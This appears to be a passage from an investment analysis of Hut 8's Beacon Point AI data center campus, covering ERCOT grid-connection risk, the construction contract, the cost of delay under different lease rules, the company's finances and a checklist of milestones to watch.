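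ERCOT used to study large projects one at a time, which works badly when many arrive together. Two 500 MW campuses might each fit on a line with 600 MW to spare, but not both. ERCOT is therefore moving to batch studies, starting with a transitional round called Batch Zero. *Soluna's 166 MW ERCOT 'Base Load' Win* (Raman, 2026) puts the requests at 438,000 MW, with nearly 90 percent still under study in September. The total is about five times the record demand on the Texas grid as of 2025, and developers will never build much of it.

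Projects that ERCOT classifies as "Base Load" can skip the new study and keep the capacity that earlier studies supported. Soluna, another bitcoin miner turned data center developer, received that status for its 166 MW campus, on condition that it answered ERCOT's requests for information. IREN announced the same status for a 2,000 MW site.

Hut 8 did not give Beacon Point's classification in its July and August releases, but both came out before Soluna and IREN announced their classifications. If the campus has Base Load status, a delay to the batch process should hardly affect it. If ERCOT is studying it as part of the batch, the results could come late, or ERCOT could approve fewer megawatts at first.

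Even Base Load status has limits. *Texas Greenlights 2GW Data Center Without Naming the Grid's Cost* (Raman, 2026) describes Batch Zero as a way of sorting the queue and points out that IREN's announcement does not show whether anyone has committed to build the lines and substations it needs. Beacon Point looks stronger there, with a utility agreement and a substation under construction, but Hut 8's releases do not give the campus's status with ERCOT.

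ERCOT's batch process hit an unexpected delay last summer, and Hut 8's shares fell after its August results. Brendler, an analyst at Rosenblatt Securities, blamed the fall mainly on ERCOT, according to Benzinga's *Hut 8 Posts Mixed Q2, Analysts Highlight Uncertainty Around Beacon Point Timeline* (2026). He still considered the risk to Beacon Point "relatively small" because Hut 8 had been able to raise $4.25 billion for the first phase in June.

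The loan is some evidence that the first building will get its power, because people lending so much against a single building would have asked hard questions about it. But they lent in June, before the delay surprised the market, and only against that building. The money also helps Hut 8 survive a delay, but it doesn't make the power arrive sooner.

John Todaro of Needham was less comfortable, writing that audit requests in Texas made the Beacon Point timeline "a bit murkier" even though management had kept its dates. He suspected "some political posturing" and thought clarity might not come until after the November elections, which have now passed.

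Governor Greg Abbott had also issued a directive on data centers, and on August 10 Hut 8 (2026) responded by affirming its commitment to "responsible data center development". Patel (2026), in *More Data Center Operators Commit to Abbott's Texas Standards*, reported the same day that Skybox Datacenters and the miner Mara were among a growing group accepting the governor's standards, and that power companies had endorsed ERCOT's batch framework. All this makes a political fight less likely, but Hut 8's pledge doesn't commit ERCOT to a date.

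"Relatively small" therefore seems about right for the first building but too confident for the second. The first hall needs only about 83 MW of utility capacity, so Hut 8 could open it with a small part of the full 1,000 MW connection. If ERCOT held back some of that capacity, the second building would probably have to wait for it.

### Construction: Jacobs, Vertiv and the cost of overruns

The engineering company Jacobs is building the first phase under a "multi-billion dollar" contract, according to King & Spalding (2026), the law firm that negotiated it for Hut 8. Vertiv, which makes power and cooling equipment for data centers, is working with Jacobs on the building's critical systems. In May Hut 8 named both companies and AEP Texas's parent company as its partners in delivering the campus, and they have experience at this scale that Hut 8 lacks.

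King & Spalding does not say who pays if the work costs more than planned. That depends on how the contract sets the price:

- Under a fixed price, Jacobs absorbs most overruns.
- Under a guaranteed maximum price, Hut 8 pays the actual cost up to a cap, and Jacobs pays for anything above it.
- Under a cost-plus contract, Hut 8 pays the actual cost and a fee, so the overrun is Hut 8's problem.

If the contract were worth $3 billion, a 10 percent overrun would cost $300 million, more than the unrestricted cash Hut 8 held in June. Because the bonds are non-recourse, Hut 8 could refuse to put in more money, but it might then lose the building.

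A fixed price rarely covers changes the customer asks for after signing. The Jacobs price should include the earlier redesign for denser racks, because King & Spalding's account of the contract already describes a building designed to the DSX template. A further change might not be included, and Hut 8 has not announced the lease terms that determine whether the tenant would have to pay for one or accept a later handover.

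Equipment is less of a worry than it was a year ago. Hut 8 said in July that it had procured the critical items with long delivery times, which usually include transformers and switchgear. But "procured" can mean ordered and not yet delivered. In August Hut 8 reported the first deliveries of such equipment at River Bend but mentioned none at Beacon Point.

When asked on the August call why investors should expect on-time delivery, Genoot said that it was the company's top priority, that the schedule used "conservative assumptions", and that Hut 8 had repeatedly energized industrial-scale sites before. Outsiders can check only the last reason, and it is only partly relevant because Hut 8's earlier sites were mostly for bitcoin mining, which needs plenty of power but can tolerate interruptions and use much simpler buildings.

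River Bend is the better guide. On the same call, Hut 8 said that workers there had begun erecting structural steel in early June and substation steel in mid-July, and that it expected to finish the foundations by the end of August. River Bend's first hall is due one quarter before Beacon Point's, so at the same pace, steel at Beacon Point should have started going up around September 2026. This is a rough test because the buildings differ in size, but it would be a bad sign if Beacon Point had no steel up by now.

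Hut 8 is also taking on more work. A Hut 8 affiliate will build the project for the lease signed on December 1, according to secwatch.observer. Hut 8 would therefore be finishing that project, opening its first hall at River Bend and preparing its first at Beacon Point within about six months in mid-2027. Jacobs's role should protect Beacon Point from some of the strain, but the same senior managers are responsible for all three projects.

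### What a six-month delay would cost

Under the rent schedule estimated earlier, the first building earns $528 million in its first full year. If the whole building opened six months late, Hut 8 would receive $264 million less in the year originally scheduled as its first. The same calculation applies to the second building.

Whether Hut 8 eventually gets the money depends on how the lease counts the 15 years:

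| Lease rule | Effect of a six-month delay on one building |
|---|---|
| Term and rent both run from handover | $264 million arrives later, and the total stays at $9.8 billion |
| Fixed end date, with annual increases on fixed dates | Hut 8 loses the first half-year, $264 million |
| Fixed end date, with annual increases counted from handover | Hut 8 loses the last half-year, about $400 million |
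| Rent starts on a fixed date, whether or not the building is ready | no rent is delayed |

The first rule is common and would not change the headline contract value. If a building opened in early 2028, its fifteenth year of rent would run into early 2043. That would also close the possible gap between the end of the base term and the last bond payment.

The delay would still be expensive. Interest on the first-phase bonds would keep accruing at about $130 million every six months, though reserves from the bond sale could cover some of it. If all of the building's base rent arrived six months late, its present value, discounted at the bond rate, would fall by about $180 million, but the contract value would not reflect this loss. The $180 million already includes the cost of waiting, so adding the interest would count that cost twice.

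Penalties for late delivery could also reduce the contract value. Data center leases often give the tenant free rent if the landlord is late, and some let the tenant leave after a final deadline. If Beacon Point's lease gave one day of free rent for each day of delay, a six-month delay would permanently cost Hut 8 another $264 million and reduce the building's base-term total to about $9.56 billion.

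Hut 8 has not disclosed whether the Beacon Point leases include late-delivery penalties, a final deadline or a right to terminate for delay. Its July release and second-quarter results mention none of these. Genoot said that tenants cannot terminate for convenience, but that doesn't rule out leaving over a missed deadline, because the tenant would then have a cause. Hut 8 also hasn't said whether any deadlines would be extended if AEP Texas or ERCOT caused the delay.

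If a missed deadline gives the tenant the right to leave, it might still stay. Beacon Point's rent per megawatt of utility capacity starts well below what Hut 8's December tenant will pay, and a company short of space would probably prefer a late building to none. But if demand for AI computing fell before the halls opened, the tenant would have a reason to leave or demand a lower rent. If it left, Hut 8 would have to find a replacement in a weak market.

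Delays can hurt shareholders long before any rent is due. *IREN Sinks 10% as Analyst Target Cuts Pile Up After Microsoft Delay* (Moadel, 2026) reports that IREN's shares fell 10 percent on November 10 as analysts cut their price targets, after a late project for Microsoft and a $6 billion funding gap. High inflation figures also contributed to the fall.

### Hut 8's income until the rent starts

Hut 8's current revenue is small compared with the rent from the leases. Its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $71.07 million, below the $76.95 million analysts expected, according to *Hut 8 Jumps 9%, MARA Rallies 8% Despite Analyst Cuts* (Moadel, 2026). At that rate, annual revenue would be about $284 million. The two Beacon Point buildings should bring in nearly four times as much, about $1.06 billion, in their first full lease years.

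Hut 8 currently gets almost none of its revenue from leasing data centers. In the second quarter, computing services, mostly bitcoin mining, brought in $72.5 million of the $74.9 million total. Digital infrastructure, the segment that will receive the AI rent, brought in $1.3 million. Verma and Mohanty report that analysts expect that segment to provide more than 80 percent of revenue by 2028.

The analysts' revenue forecast of $1.2 billion for 2028 leaves limited room for delay. If Hut 8 spreads rent evenly in its accounts, a full year of rent from River Bend and the first Beacon Point building would be about $1.1 billion. The analysts therefore seem to assume that both will be running at or near full capacity from early 2028, with a small contribution from the second Beacon Point building. If the first building were not complete until July, revenue for the year would be about $330 million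 lower.

Hut 8's current earnings matter more if something goes wrong with the project, because they are one of the few sources of cash outside the project accounts. Adjusted EBITDA, a measure of profit before interest, tax, depreciation and several other items, was $10.4 million in the second quarter. At that rate, a year's earnings would cover about a sixth of a year's interest on the first-phase bonds. Brendler called Hut 8's earnings "largely irrelevant" until the AI leases start in mid-2027, which is reasonable for estimating what the company will be worth if everything opens on time.

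Selling shares to pay for an overrun has also become less attractive. Hut 8's stock fell 36 percent, from $96.35 on August 5 to $61.78 on November 11, so raising the same amount would take about 56 percent more shares. Analysts had just cut their price targets, citing more hurdles for AI data center growth.

All the rent at Beacon Point will come from one tenant, which accounts for about 55 percent of the $35.4 billion base-term value of Hut 8's AI leases. Moadel reports that analysts downgraded Riot Platforms, another miner moving into AI, because it relied heavily on Anthropic as a tenant. Beacon Point's tenant has a very high credit rating, so the risk of missed payments is lower. But if a building is late, a single tenant has a lot of bargaining power, particularly when the landlord is still constructing a second building for it.

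### What to check, in order

1. **Hut 8's third-quarter report, filed on November 4.** It should show whether the company still expected first power by March 2027 and the first hall by September.
2. **Beacon Point's status in ERCOT's Batch Zero.** Base Load status for all 1,000 MW would remove most of the remaining doubt about grid capacity. Status for only 500 MW would leave the second building exposed.
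3. **The annual report for 2026, due around March 1, 2027, and any leases filed with it.** US rules generally require companies to file contracts on which their business substantially depends, though they may black out some terms. The leases would show what starts the rent, when the 15 years end, and what the tenant can do about a delay.
4. **First power at Beacon Point, due by the end of March 2027.** This would show that AEP Texas and Hut 8 had finished enough of the connection to begin testing. The number of megawatts available matters as much as the date.
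5. **The first hall at River Bend, due by the end of June 2027.** It would be Hut 8's first handover of a large AI data hall, and a delay there would be a warning for Beacon Point.
6. **Handover and acceptance of the first Beacon Point hall, due by the end of September 2027.** Acceptance is the stronger evidence, because a tenant can receive a hall and still reject the work.
7. **Hut 8's results for the third and fourth quarters of 2027.** Lease revenue from Beacon Point would show that the lease had begun, and cash received from the tenant would show that it was paying.
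8. **The first hall in the second building, due by the end of June 2028.** Until Hut 8 delivers it, half of the $19.6 billion still depends on construction.
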